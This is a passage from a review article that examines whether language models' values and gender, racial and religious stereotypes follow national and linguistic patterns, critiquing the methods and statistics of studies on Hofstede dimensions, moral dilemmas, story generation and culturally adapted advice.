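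A local language can even weaken the effect of a nationality. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had JEV answer Hofstede's questions as matched Saudi and American characters. JEV is a model that returns probabilities for answer options instead of writing text. The Saudi and American answers differed in the direction Hofstede's scores predict, but by less in Arabic than in English. The language of the questions seemed to matter more here than the language of the character descriptions.

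For everyday norms, as Eriksson and colleagues found, local languages likewise increased the differences between societies more than they improved accuracy.

### Debate statements in English and Chinese

Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues report in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* that models reflect the culture of the country that developed them and mostly keep those values when the language changes. This seems to conflict with the results above.

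Researchers collected 281 statements from the debating website Kialo, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned", and scored what agreeing with each would imply on Hofstede's dimensions. Agreeing with this one, for example, counts as low acceptance of unequal power. Two American models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, judged the statements in English, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5, judged them in Chinese. The differences between the two pairs of models followed those between Americans and Chinese people on all six dimensions.

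However, this comparison used only the statements on which the groups disagreed. Suppose the American and Chinese models judge 100 statements and disagree on ten, with the American models giving the individualistic answer on seven of these and the Chinese models on three. If each individualistic answer scores 1 and each collectivist answer −1, the gap between the groups' average scores is 0.8 on those ten statements but only 0.08 on all 100. Leaving out the shared answers makes the gap ten times as large without changing its direction.

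The researchers also published each model's average score over all the relevant statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. The next table averages these scores across the two models in each group and adds Hofstede's national scores as listed by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn.

| Dimension | Americans | Chinese people | American models, in English | Chinese models, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 40 | 80 | −0.31 | −0.24 |
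| Individualism | 91 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Masculinity | 62 | 66 | −0.46 | −0.28 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 46 | 30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Long-term orientation | 26 | 87 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Indulgence | 68 | 24 | −0.16 | −0.30 |

On five dimensions, the groups still differ in the same direction as people do, but two models from the same country often differ more from each other than the groups do. In English, for example, the American models GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 scored 0.18 and 1.09 on long-term orientation.

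The scoring is another source of uncertainty. The same four models classified what each statement measures, and some statements are only loosely related to what they were said to measure. For example, the models counted wanting Britain to stay in the European Union if the only alternative was a hard Brexit as a wish to avoid uncertainty. Four people checked a sample of the scores and often disagreed with one another.

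The two studies agree on the effect of language. When the four models switched from English to Chinese, 12 of their 24 scores moved towards Chinese values, ten moved away and two stayed the same. Only four of the changes were statistically significant, and three of those were away from Chinese values.

The studies differ on whether a developer's nationality matters. Negru and colleagues tested only two models per country, and DeepSeek did not fit the pattern. Haslett and colleagues provide stronger evidence, having compared twenty models and found little effect of origin.

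### Moral dilemmas in many languages

The Moral Machine's Western, Eastern and Southern clusters of countries allow a more direct test. In *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024) gave several models 6,500 of the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas in the ten languages of the original website, then grouped the languages by the models' choices.

To compare these groups with the human ones, they assigned each language to the cluster containing most of the countries where it is official. Portuguese counted as Western because Angola, Brazil and Portugal outnumbered Macau. French did too, although France belongs to the Southern cluster. Spanish was the only Southern language, so the test could hardly show whether a Southern group exists.

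No model reproduced the three clusters. Spanish never formed its own group, perhaps because much of the Spanish training text comes from Spain. Three of the seven models with usable answers chose more or less at random. Llama 3 70B clearly preferred saving fewer people over more, and pets over people.

Some of these results may reflect the test more than the models' values. Across all the models, 38% of the Arabic sessions contained an unusable answer, compared with 1% of the English ones. GPT-3.5 preferred to spare fewer people in this study, but more people in an earlier study, where Takemoto asked which outcome was better for autonomous driving.

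*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 19 models and 107 languages, using machine translation. Few of the models matched human preferences well, and the models did about as well in languages with little text as in major ones. If models learned the values of native speakers from the text those speakers wrote, we would expect a better match in languages with more training text. But the generally poor match could hide such a difference. Both studies also used models that are now obsolete.

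*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) looked at the reasons models give for their moral judgements. The most common type of reasoning in Arabic, Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish was utilitarian, which judges actions by their consequences. Appeals to God's commands made up at most 3% in any language. The judgements differed between languages more than the reasoning did.

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) gives the hypothesis more support. It found that models' moral judgements varied with the language of the prompt and that English norms did not dominate everywhere. But variation alone doesn't show that a model has picked up the speakers' culture. In Bulté and Rigouts Terryn's study, the models' answers also varied with the language, but mostly without getting closer to the values of its speakers.

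### Names, wording and values

A prompt's language has a more visible effect on stories. In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write stories and news reports in English, French and Chinese about people in various occupations. They picked out cultural details, such as croissants in French texts and Sichuan food in Chinese ones, and had a model rate from 1 to 7 how relevant each was to the three cultural settings. On average, the details scored 2.4 to 4.8 points higher for the setting associated with the prompt's language than for the other two. But only 6.6% of the texts contained such details.

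The researchers then trained a program to guess the original language of each detail. It was right 99% of the time with the original wording, 72% after they translated the details into English and 56% after they also removed names. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. Much of the apparent cultural difference was therefore in wording and names, though some remained without them.

The language of the prompt can also affect political judgements. Buyl and colleagues, whose work Bulté and Rigouts Terryn review, found that models prompted in Chinese were more favourable to political figures who support Chinese values. People write about such figures very differently in different languages, so the training text may give a clear signal. Attitudes to abortion or levels of trust in strangers may differ less clearly between training texts in different languages.

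Naming a country instead draws on what people write about that country, including clichés. When Bulté and Rigouts Terryn asked Gemini to describe an ideal job as a Dutch person, it described leading bicycle tours past windmills and tulip fields. Several of Llama's answers as a Russian began with "Comrade". Naming a country can therefore bring a model's answers closer to the survey average while making the person it portrays less believable.

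A model that is better at a language does not necessarily match its speakers' values better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, compared three families of models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. In Google's Gemma family, models that were better at a language also matched its speakers' values better, but the relationship was inconsistent in the OpenAI and OLMo families. Mohammadi and colleagues studied much smaller and older models and found no convincing evidence that multilingual ones captured moral differences between countries better than monolingual ones.

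The effect of the prompt's language also varies more between models than the effect of naming a country. When only the language changed, the correlation with national scores on Hofstede's individualism was 0.79 for GPT-4o and 0.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but −0.25 for Qwen and −0.31 for Mistral Large. When the prompt named the country in English, the correlations for all four models were between 0.74 and 0.89.

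## Whether models' stereotypes follow national patterns

Among people, different biases correlate with different features of a nation. Men's hostile sexism is strongest in countries where women have the least power, and men's and women's descriptions of their own personalities differ more in richer countries. If models learned national stereotypes along with national languages, their biases should vary between languages and countries in similar ways.

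### Job candidates in four languages

Choi and colleagues compared models with Lee and Ashton's data on how men and women in 48 countries describe themselves. Each model played a hiring manager who had just decided to hire "Candidate A" and was told only the candidate's sex. It then judged how well 100 statements from a personality questionnaire described the candidate. The researchers mentioned the hiring decision because evidence of competence usually makes people rely less on stereotypes.

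They tested three American models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three East Asian ones (DeepSeek from China, HyperCLOVA X from South Korea, and Syn-Pro, which a Korean and a Japanese company built for Japan). Each model rated 400 male and 400 female candidates in each of four languages. The table gives the gender gap in Emotionality as Cohen's d, where positive figures mean higher scores for women. The human figures are for the United States, Hong Kong (in place of mainland China), Japan and South Korea.

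| | English | Chinese | Japanese | Korean | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People, describing themselves** | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 | |
| Gemini | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| GPT | 1.76 | 1.35 | 1.47 | 0.93 | 0.8 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.4 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.22 | −0.4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.26 | −0.6 |
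| Claude | 1.49 | 1.52 | 1.72 | 2.04 | −1.0 |

The models' gaps range from 0.06 to 2.04, a spread about 2.5 times as wide as that among people in the 48 countries (0.41 to 1.19). If scores follow a bell curve, Claude's gap in Korean means that a randomly chosen woman would score above a randomly chosen man 93% of the time, compared with 61% among South Koreans.

A model could exaggerate every gap and still reproduce the national pattern, as long as its gap was largest in English and smallest in Korean. The last column tests this with Spearman's rank correlation. For people, the languages rank English 1, Chinese 2, Japanese 3 and Korean 4. For Claude, they rank 4, 3, 2 and 1. The differences in rank are 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares add up to 20, so

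rank correlation = 1 − (6 × 20) ÷ (4 × (4² − 1)) = −1

Gemini's order matches the human one exactly and Claude's reverses it. The six correlations average −0.1.

Four languages are too few to conclude much about any single model. A random order has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one, so if all six models ordered the languages at random, there would be a 23% chance of at least one match. Gemini's English and Chinese gaps differ by only 0.01, while margins of error in this study are typically about 0.15 in each direction. The spread of Gemini's gaps across languages is also only about a third of the human spread.

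The gap depends far more on the model than on the language. Differences between models account for 92% of the variation among the 24 gaps in the table, and differences between languages account for less than 1%. Averaged over the six models, the gap is between 0.71 and 0.84 in every language, whereas the human gap is more than twice as large in the United States as in South Korea.

The human figures come from people describing themselves, while the models judged a stranger, so the table doesn't show whether the models stereotype others more or less strongly than Koreans or Americans do. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and compare only the sizes of the gaps.

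Even the sizes of the biases are hard to compare, because d is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. In human studies, the standard deviation reflects differences between individuals, whereas for a model it reflects variation between repeated runs of the same task. Suppose a model rates women 3.4 and men 3.3 on average. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.05, d is 2, but if it is 0.5, d is 0.2. The researchers also shuffled which number stood for agreement in each run, so a model that sometimes misread the scale would give more varied ratings and appear less biased. This could explain part of the difference between the American and East Asian models.

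A model can also closely match the overall score while differing on its parts. Syn-Pro's overall gap in Japanese (0.54) was near the Japanese baseline (0.47), but its gap was larger than the baseline for sentimentality (0.63 against 0.39) and smaller for fearfulness (0.26 against 0.41). For anxiety, its gap was slightly in the opposite direction from the gap among Japanese people.

### Answering a question and writing a script

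A better baseline for stereotypes is what people say men and women in their country typically do. For *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male When Generating*, Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026) asked 695 people (260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States) who most often does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Respondents answered on a five-point scale from "almost always" men to "almost always" women.

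The researchers recruited through Facebook, so their samples were younger, more urban and better educated than the national populations. The American sample was small, but its answers about jobs correlated at 0.95 with official employment figures. The Indian answers correlated at only 0.42, mostly because official statistics cover informal work poorly.

People in all four countries saw engineering as men's work and care of the elderly as women's. The countries differed more on service jobs. For instance, Americans strongly associated secretaries with women, while Indians associated them with men.

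Kazemi and colleagues then put the same question to eight models: GPT-5.1, four general-purpose open models, and three models adapted for India, Kenya or Nigeria. The answers of the five general-purpose models had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's answers. As with everyday norms, a high correlation within each country is weaker evidence that the models know how India differs from the United States.

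The models were less accurate in their writing than in their direct answers. When asked for a film script, podcast or other piece of media about, for example, an Indian person working as a cook, a model had to choose the character's sex. The correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23, and characters were more often male than the direct answers implied. For the five general models, the share of men rose from 44% in direct answers to 66% in generated media. For cooks, it rose from 16% to 79%. These shares are approximate because the researchers converted the five-point scale into percentages, for example by counting "most often men" as 75% male.

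Part of the change comes from having to choose a sex for each character. If a model estimates that 75% of the people in a job are men and always writes the more likely sex, every character in that job will be a man. But this would also make every character in a mostly female job a woman, so it can't explain the result for cooks.

The shift towards men depended on the language of the prompt, even though every prompt named the character's nationality. In English, the shift was small and not statistically significant for Indian, Kenyan and Nigerian characters. Compared with English prompts about the same country, it was four to six times as large in Hindi and Yoruba and about twice as large in Swahili. There was no shift in Hausa, the other Nigerian language tested.

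The researchers also tried telling the models to match the real share of men and women doing each role in the country named. This did not reliably improve the results, although the models could describe those shares fairly well when asked. When told to balance the sexes, GPT-5.1 wrote too many women into roles that people associate with men, so the correlation between its writing and the survey fell from 0.45 to −0.22.

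A model can therefore describe a national pattern accurately without following it when it writes. A questionnaire would have shown that most of these models are reasonably accurate about who does which job, but it would not have revealed the errors in their scripts.

### Harmful associations in ten languages

In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) looked for many kinds of stereotypes without choosing them in advance. They had 23 models write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Native speakers translated the prompts, each of which set one fact about the main character, such as a low income or a religion, and one situation, such as a job interview. Three models then extracted 19 characteristics from each story, including age, education, occupation and immigration status.

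The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often, using a measure called lift:

lift = share of one group with a characteristic ÷ share of all characters with it

Le Jeune and colleagues report, for example, that low-income characters had only a basic education 2.6 times as often as characters overall. Other associations are harmless, such as the one between being a child and being a student. 247 people therefore rated whether each of the 1,580 associations reinforced a harmful stereotype.

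Every model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All 23 gave non-binary characters jobs in the arts disproportionately often, and 12 overrepresented Jewish characters among people working in business, finance or law. More capable models did no better. Every model produced some associations that it rated harmful itself, so, as with the scripts, a model may write a problem into a story even when it can identify it.

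About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while links between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages spoken in developing countries. This count probably overstates how local the stereotypes are, because an association just above the threshold in Dutch and just below it in Spanish is counted as present in one language and absent in the other.

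Le Jeune and colleagues compared languages by the share of harmful associations they had in common. French, Italian and Dutch formed one group, and Spanish and Portuguese formed a weaker one. Language family alone can't explain the first group, because Dutch is Germanic and the other two are Romance. The group doesn't follow the cultural zones either, since France and Italy are in Catholic Europe with Spain, while the Netherlands is in Protestant Europe. The researchers suggest that Spanish and Portuguese stories resemble each other because models set many of both in Latin America.

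They also found signs that models adapt to the society associated with a language. When prompted in a society's language, models tended to produce more harmful associations about its minorities and fewer about its majority. In stories in French, the minorities included Muslims and people from North Africa. Christians were an exception, with more harmful associations in the languages where they are the majority. Some stereotypes did not adapt. In all ten languages, including Arabic, at least one model portrayed Muslim characters as immigrants more often than it did characters overall, which fits Western Europe much better than Egypt or Morocco.

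All the raters lived in the United Kingdom, and about 90% were white. The researchers chose a single country to keep the ratings consistent, and they treat their counts as minimums because British people may not recognise stereotypes that are insulting in India or Ukraine. The counts could also be too high if Indians or Ukrainians would consider some of the associations harmless. The choice of raters may also have affected how the languages were grouped. British people know the stereotypes of neighbouring countries better than those of distant ones, which could make the overlap between French, Italian and Dutch stand out.

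### The same stereotypes in thirty European languages

Free stories show which stereotypes a model produces unprompted, but the differences between languages are noisy. A fixed list of sentences makes languages easier to compare. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) used sentences about 16 gender stereotypes, translated from English into 29 other European languages. In Slovak, for example, "I am emotional" is "Som emotívny" for a man and "Som emotívna" for a woman. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave the two versions. Where a sentence was the same for men and women, they added "he said" or "she said", or the equivalent with "the man" and "the woman".

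Across 24 models, the strongest stereotypes were the same in every language. Women were stereotyped as beautiful, empathetic and neat, and men as leaders and as strong, tough and professional. The languages include Swedish, Polish, Greek, Russian and Turkish, whose speakers live in societies with very different levels of sexism. Larger models had stronger stereotypes, and further training to follow instructions did not remove them.

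This is good evidence that the content of the main gender stereotypes varies little across Europe in these models. It is weaker evidence about their strength, which could be greater in Russian than in Swedish even if the order were the same. The method also can't find a stereotype that exists only in Greece, because it uses the same list for every language.

### Comparisons with national indices

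In *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's gender bias tracks inequality between countries. They asked 13 models to write persuasive messages for pairs of scenarios that differed only in the recipient's sex, such as asking a male or female co-worker to swap lunch shifts. All the models wrote more warmly and emotionally to women, and more directly and practically to men. For example, when asked to persuade a sibling to join in learning a language, Llama 3.3 mentioned careers to a brother and quality time to a sister.

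GPT-4o compared each pair on 19 qualities, such as politeness or appeals to logic, giving scores from −3 to 3. The researchers averaged each quality's scores over all pairs, then added up the 19 averages, ignoring their signs, to get a model's gender gap. Human readers agreed with the overall direction, though they often disagreed about individual pairs.

They then had one model, GPT-5-mini, write in 16 languages. For 15 of them, they compared the gender gap with the Gender Inequality Index, a United Nations measure that covers women's health, political representation and work. They chose languages that belong mainly to one country, meaning that at least 75% of the country's people speak it natively and at least 75% of its native speakers live there. This avoids the problem that many nations share languages such as Spanish and English. The countries ranged from Denmark, ranked most equal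 in the world, to Cambodia, ranked 136th.

There was no correlation. The model favoured the same qualities for each sex in all the languages, though the size of the gap varied somewhat. The gap was larger in Chinese than in every other language except English.

The result is weak evidence against national patterns. It covers one model, and the requests were in English, with an instruction to answer in another language. This design isolates the effect of the output language but may leave English associations in place. The expected correlation is also unclear. A model that copied national levels of hostile sexism might have a larger gap in Khmer than in Danish, while one that copied how men and women describe themselves might show the opposite. A model that did both could show no correlation.

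Baskara (2025), in *Cross-linguistic Social Bias in LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested a value dimension instead: Hofstede's masculinity, which contrasts competition with care. The test used multiple-choice questions in Dutch, English, Spanish and Turkish about gender, age, disability, physical appearance, sexual orientation and social class. In one, a man and a woman arrive late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The bias score for such questions is

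(stereotyped answers − reversed answers) ÷ all ambiguous questions

For Phi-3.5 mini, a small Microsoft model, the correlation between bias and masculinity was 0.016 on ambiguous questions and 0.009 on questions with a clear answer. Baskara reports that the relationship is statistically significant. Correlations this small can be significant because the calculation treats every answer as a separate observation, and the published figures imply around 90,000 of them. But masculinity has only four values here, one per country, so a comparison of cultures has a sample of four. Correlating the four languages' average scores instead gives −0.15 and −0.26, which are too weak to support a conclusion with so few points.

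The thesis also concludes that languages without grammatical gender show more bias, but its overall bias scores are higher on average for Spanish and Dutch, which have grammatical gender, than for English and Turkish, which do not. All the overall scores are within 0.02 of zero, so neither conclusion is secure.

### Race and religion

Most of this research is about gender, but human prejudices about race, religion or immigrants may follow other national characteristics. *From Language to Country to Valence* (Sun, 2026) included race and religion and compared countries that share a language. It used 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French or German. The English posts came equally from Canadian and Australian forums, and the Spanish posts came equally from Spain and Mexico.

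Six models, all from 2024 or earlier, chose ten times between two versions of each post, such as one about Christians and one about Muslims. The score measures how one-sided the choices were:

score = |stereotyped choices − 5| ÷ 5

A model that chose the stereotyped version eight times out of ten scores 0.6. Random choices would score 0.25 on average, because ten coin flips seldom split evenly. The table shows the averages for the six models.

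| Posts | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Canada | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| English, Australia | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Spanish, Spain | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Spanish, Mexico | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| French | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| German | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.35 |

On gender, Canadian and Australian posts differ more than any two of the four languages do, which a single figure for English would hide. Religion had the highest score in every language. German had the highest scores of the four languages for race and religion but not for gender, so a language's score for one kind of bias is a poor predictor of its score for another.

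The scores don't show which countries' posts drew more prejudice from the models. Ten stereotyped choices score 1, and so do ten reversed ones, so a model that avoided every stereotype would get the same score as one that always followed them. The posts also covered different subjects in each country, so differences in the scores may reflect the subject instead of the country.

To test whether the human findings on prejudice hold for models, researchers would need to match each bias with the national characteristic that predicts it among people. They could compare stories about immigrants with a nation's tightness, for example, or stories about overweight people with its obesity rate. A single index of gender inequality or masculinity is of little use for testing either link.

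### Values, media, grammar or the model's maker

The evidence that stereotypes follow value dimensions is weak. Yoruba and Hausa are both languages of Nigeria, so no single score for Nigerian values can explain why scripts shifted towards men in one and not in the other. On average, the gaps in Choi and colleagues' study were about the same size in all four languages, and the leading stereotypes in EuroGEST were the same across Europe. However, none of these studies was a good test for a moderate relationship, and Le Jeune and colleagues found some adaptation to local minorities.

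Local media is a plausible influence, but the present figures can't confirm it. Kazemi and colleagues point out that men make up about 75% of characters in film and television, which is closer to the 66% in the models' scripts than to the 44% in their direct answers. Models may have learned to write scripts from such material. But the 75% is one general figure, so it can't explain differences between languages. Researchers would need the separate shares of male characters in Hindi, Yoruba, Swahili and Hausa productions to do that.

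Grammar doesn't explain those differences either. Hindi and Hausa both have grammatical gender, but Hindi showed the shift and Hausa didn't. Yoruba and Swahili, which use the same pronoun for "he" and "she", both showed it. Grammar can still force a model to choose a sex in individual sentences, as in Slovak, but it doesn't determine which one the model chooses.

Differences between models are much larger, but a developer's nationality doesn't reliably predict them. In Choi and colleagues' study, the American models had an average gap of 1.27 and the East Asian ones 0.24, but among the American models, Gemini's average was less than half of Claude's. Even two models from the same company can lean in opposite directions. In StereoTales, Le Jeune and colleagues found that about 60% of GPT-5.4's characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

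The text that developers use for tuning may affect a model's stereotypes more than where the developers work. Of the eight models Kazemi and colleagues studied, only UlizaLlama3, a model for Swahili speakers, shifted towards women in its writing. Its developers had tuned it on conversations dominated by pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, a Nigerian model with the same underlying design, shifted strongly towards men. This is only one pair of models, and they differ in other ways, but the contrast is consistent with the Fanar experiment, in which example answers changed a model's values more than additional Arabic text did.

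Models from different makers nevertheless share many stereotypes. A quarter of the harmful associations in StereoTales appeared in at least half of the 23 models. The most likely explanation is that models learn many of the same stereotypes from similar training text, while tuning affects how strongly each model expresses them. The language of the prompt then changes some details. This is an inference, because these studies did not vary the training text.

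### How many countries a fair test needs

The number of countries depends on how strong a relationship the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a standard approximation is

countries needed = 3 + (2.8 ÷ artanh r)²

where r is the true correlation and artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent, a function on most scientific calculators.

| True correlation | Countries needed |
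|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

Among people, Glick and colleagues found a correlation of −0.53 across countries between men's hostile sexism and women's economic and political power. Detecting this correlation in a model's output would require about 26 countries even if the model reproduced it perfectly, and 40 or more if it reproduced it with some error. With 15 languages, Pauli and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.67 or stronger. Four languages are too few to test for a correlation, though they can illustrate one.

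Neighbouring countries are not independent evidence, so a test should include countries from many regions, and more countries than the table indicates. It should also control for national income, which is related both to values and to how much text a country publishes.

It is hard to compare many countries by language, because too few languages belong mainly to one country and have reliable models and translations. EuroGEST comes closest to a large enough sample, with thirty languages, but all are European. Researchers could instead test 60 or more countries by changing only the country named in the prompt, and take the human figures from the survey of sexism in 62 countries. They could then repeat the test in local languages for a smaller set of countries, since Kazemi and colleagues found that English prompts can miss a bias.

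Researchers should have the models write stories as well as answer questions, because the two can give opposite impressions. The human and model measures should cover the same thing. If the survey asks who usually works as a secretary, the researchers should count who works as a secretary in the stories. They should also test several models, because a single model, like Gemini or Claude in the four-language comparison, could match or reverse the human order by chance.

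## Using cultural context in answers to people

Suppose a woman in Lagos and a woman in Stockholm each ask a chatbot whether to take a job abroad, far from their ageing parents. The facts in the two answers should differ, because Nigeria and Sweden have different public home care, visa rules and costs for a flight home. The tone might also differ, for example in how bluntly the model mentions resentment towards a parent. The options might differ too, since hiring a carer may be realistic in one city and sending money to a sibling who stays may be more realistic in the other.

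Adapting the verdict to the user's country is the controversial part. If the model tells the Swede to go and the Nigerian to stay when their circumstances are otherwise alike, it has used nationality to decide what each owes her parents. Getting the facts right requires only knowledge of the country, but adapting the verdict also requires an assumption about the user's values, or a decision by the developer that national norms should count regardless of them.

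### Ten dilemmas in ten countries

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, an April 2026 audit by independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, included almost the same dilemma. An eldest child has a career opportunity abroad. The parents say they will be fine but are visibly struggling, and the extended family says that staying is a duty. The other nine dilemmas included an arranged marriage, an unhappy marriage, therapy that the family considers shameful, and a doctor who dismisses a patient's concerns.

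Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 840 replies in total. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), with 3 as balanced. To separate the effects of language and nationality, the researcher varied the prompt's language and whether the prompt contained a sentence such as "I am from India." The second column below averages nine countries, except in the first row, which is an American baseline.

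| Prompt | Average | Nigeria | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no country named | 4.23 | | | |
| Local language, no country named | 3.94 | 4.17 | 3.15 | 3.90 |
| Local language, country named | 3.74 | 3.77 | 2.93 | 3.63 |
| English, country named | 3.71 | 3.78 | 3.05 | 3.50 |

Naming Nigeria lowered the score by 0.40, but the advice remained clearly individualist. The local language used for Nigeria was English, so its last two rows repeat the same test, and their scores differ by 0.01. Across the nine countries, naming the country in a local-language prompt lowered the score by 0.20 on average. The drop was largest for Mexico (0.53), while the scores for Brazil and Germany rose slightly.

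When the prompt named the country, using the local language instead of English made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.4's advice.

The models were not individualistic about everything. When users were certain that a manager had made a harmful decision, all three tended to recommend caution and deference. The researcher suggests that the models learned this from human-resources guides and similar workplace advice.

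The two scoring models agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.58). The researcher also told them each user's country, which may have influenced their scores. Comparing replies for the same country with and without its name in the prompt largely avoids that problem, because the scoring models knew the country both times.

### A doubtful yardstick for Nigeria and Japan

The audit's main result is that the advice scored, on average, 0.76 points more individualist than the WVS figures for the same countries. The gap was widest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points, while the advice for Japan scored 0.43 points less individualist than the WVS figure. The researcher concludes that models push Western values on Nigerians and advise Japanese users according to an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded.

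These gaps are unreliable because several of the survey questions don't measure what the audit says they do. Three other studies give the subject or wording of the questions: *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) for question 31, *Measuring the Machine* (2026) for question 45, and Abels and colleagues for question 71.

| WVS question | The audit's label | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
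| 31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
| 45 | Attitudes to divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| 71 | Authority | How much confidence people have in the government |

The audit therefore compared the advice on the dilemma about the eldest child with opinions about female executives. The WVS has a much more suitable question, about whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, but the audit did not use it.

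The conversion to a five-point scale is also a problem. On question 45, Nigeria scores exactly 1 and Japan exactly 5. The researcher describes these values as the ends of the answer scale, which would mean every Nigerian respondent gave one extreme answer and every Japanese respondent gave the other. The scores more likely show where countries stand relative to one another. If so, subtracting them from the advice's score doesn't measure how far the advice is from a nation's values.

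The Japanese reversal depends heavily on this benchmark. Advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, which is on the individualist side of the scale and almost the same as the average for Chinese users (3.65). It looks too collectivist only when compared with a Japanese benchmark of about 4.1.

Other evidence gives the stereotype explanation some support. In *How Well Do LLMs Represent Values Across Cultures?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, for advice, each time assigning them one of 36 nationalities. The models tended to give collectivist advice for Japan and individualist advice for the United States, although the two countries have similar individualism scores in the edition of Hofstede's data that the study used. The United States scores 60 in that edition but 91 in an older one, so whether the models are wrong about Japan depends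 partly on which edition is right.

### Why another test found almost no effect

Naming a country had almost no average effect on Claude Sonnet 4's advice in Pourdavood's test, but the audit describes large effects in all three of its models. The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference. Pourdavood's users wrote "from Egypt", which could describe a Swedish engineer working in Cairo. The audit's users stated that they were from a country, which tells a model more about their upbringing.

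The topics and scoring also differed. Pourdavood's dilemmas included politics and the economy, where family duty hardly matters. Conservative shifts on different questions could also cancel out in the average. The audit used dilemmas that set the individual against family, community or authority, and scored them all in the same direction.

The two results are closer than they appear from their summaries. The audit's average drop in individualism was 0.20, about a quarter of the standard deviation of 0.73 in one of its scoring models' scores. Pourdavood's largest average shift was 0.17. The audit's effect was also much stronger for Gemini than for Claude. For Claude, the margin of error for the effect of naming a country in English ran from a large collectivist shift to a slight individualist one, so naming a country may have had no effect.

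A direct test would give one model the same dilemmas with either "I am from Nigeria" or "I am writing from Nigeria", and collect many replies to each version. It would also need a version for a Nigerian living in Stockholm, to show whether the model responds to nationality or location.

### How much a country tells you about a person

Adapting the verdict to a country would be more defensible if people's values followed closely from where they live. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) partly tested this in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* by comparing ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4 and Mistral Large, with 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They used 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey of 2023 and 2024.

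The researchers asked each model every question 20 times and used its most common answer. For each person and question, they then calculated

agreement = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of answer options)

and averaged the results over the questions that all the models had answered. For example, if a model chooses 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 and a person chooses 7, their agreement is 1 − 2/11, or 0.82.

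| Groups compared | Difference in average agreement |
|---|---|
| Swedes and Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants and Muslims | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable with their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

In every row, the models agreed more with the group named first. Agreement was higher for people with more education and lower for more religious people. The models agreed less with Catholics than with Protestants, and their agreement with Orthodox Christians and Muslims was among the lowest. These figures compare religious groups across all the countries, so part of the difference may come from where the groups live.

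Wightman and colleagues then measured how well different facts about people predicted their agreement with a model. Country alone accounted for 7% (Mistral Large) to 28% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, occupation, religion and age, predicted agreement about as well as country or somewhat worse. Country and these characteristics together accounted for 28% to 43% of the variation, depending on the model.

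Personal characteristics such as education, income and religion explain little of the variation between countries. When the researchers reweighted the national samples to have the same mix of these characteristics, the differences between countries barely shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.032 to 0.029. A country's name therefore carries information that these characteristics do not.

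The type of question matters too. On 21 items about basic values, based on Schwartz's theory, country accounted for much less of the variation in agreement with the GPT and DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium than it did on the wider set of questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception. The wider set covered topics such as gay rights, climate change and the European Union, and the researchers suggest that answers to these may reflect a country's politics and media. Two people who disagree about the European Union may care equally about security or tradition.

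These percentages measure how much people agree with a model, not what they value. In the example above, someone who chose 3 would agree with the model as much as the person who chose 7, although they are on opposite sides of the question. The study also includes no African country, so it can't show how much Nigerians differ from one another.

### Guessing values from a location

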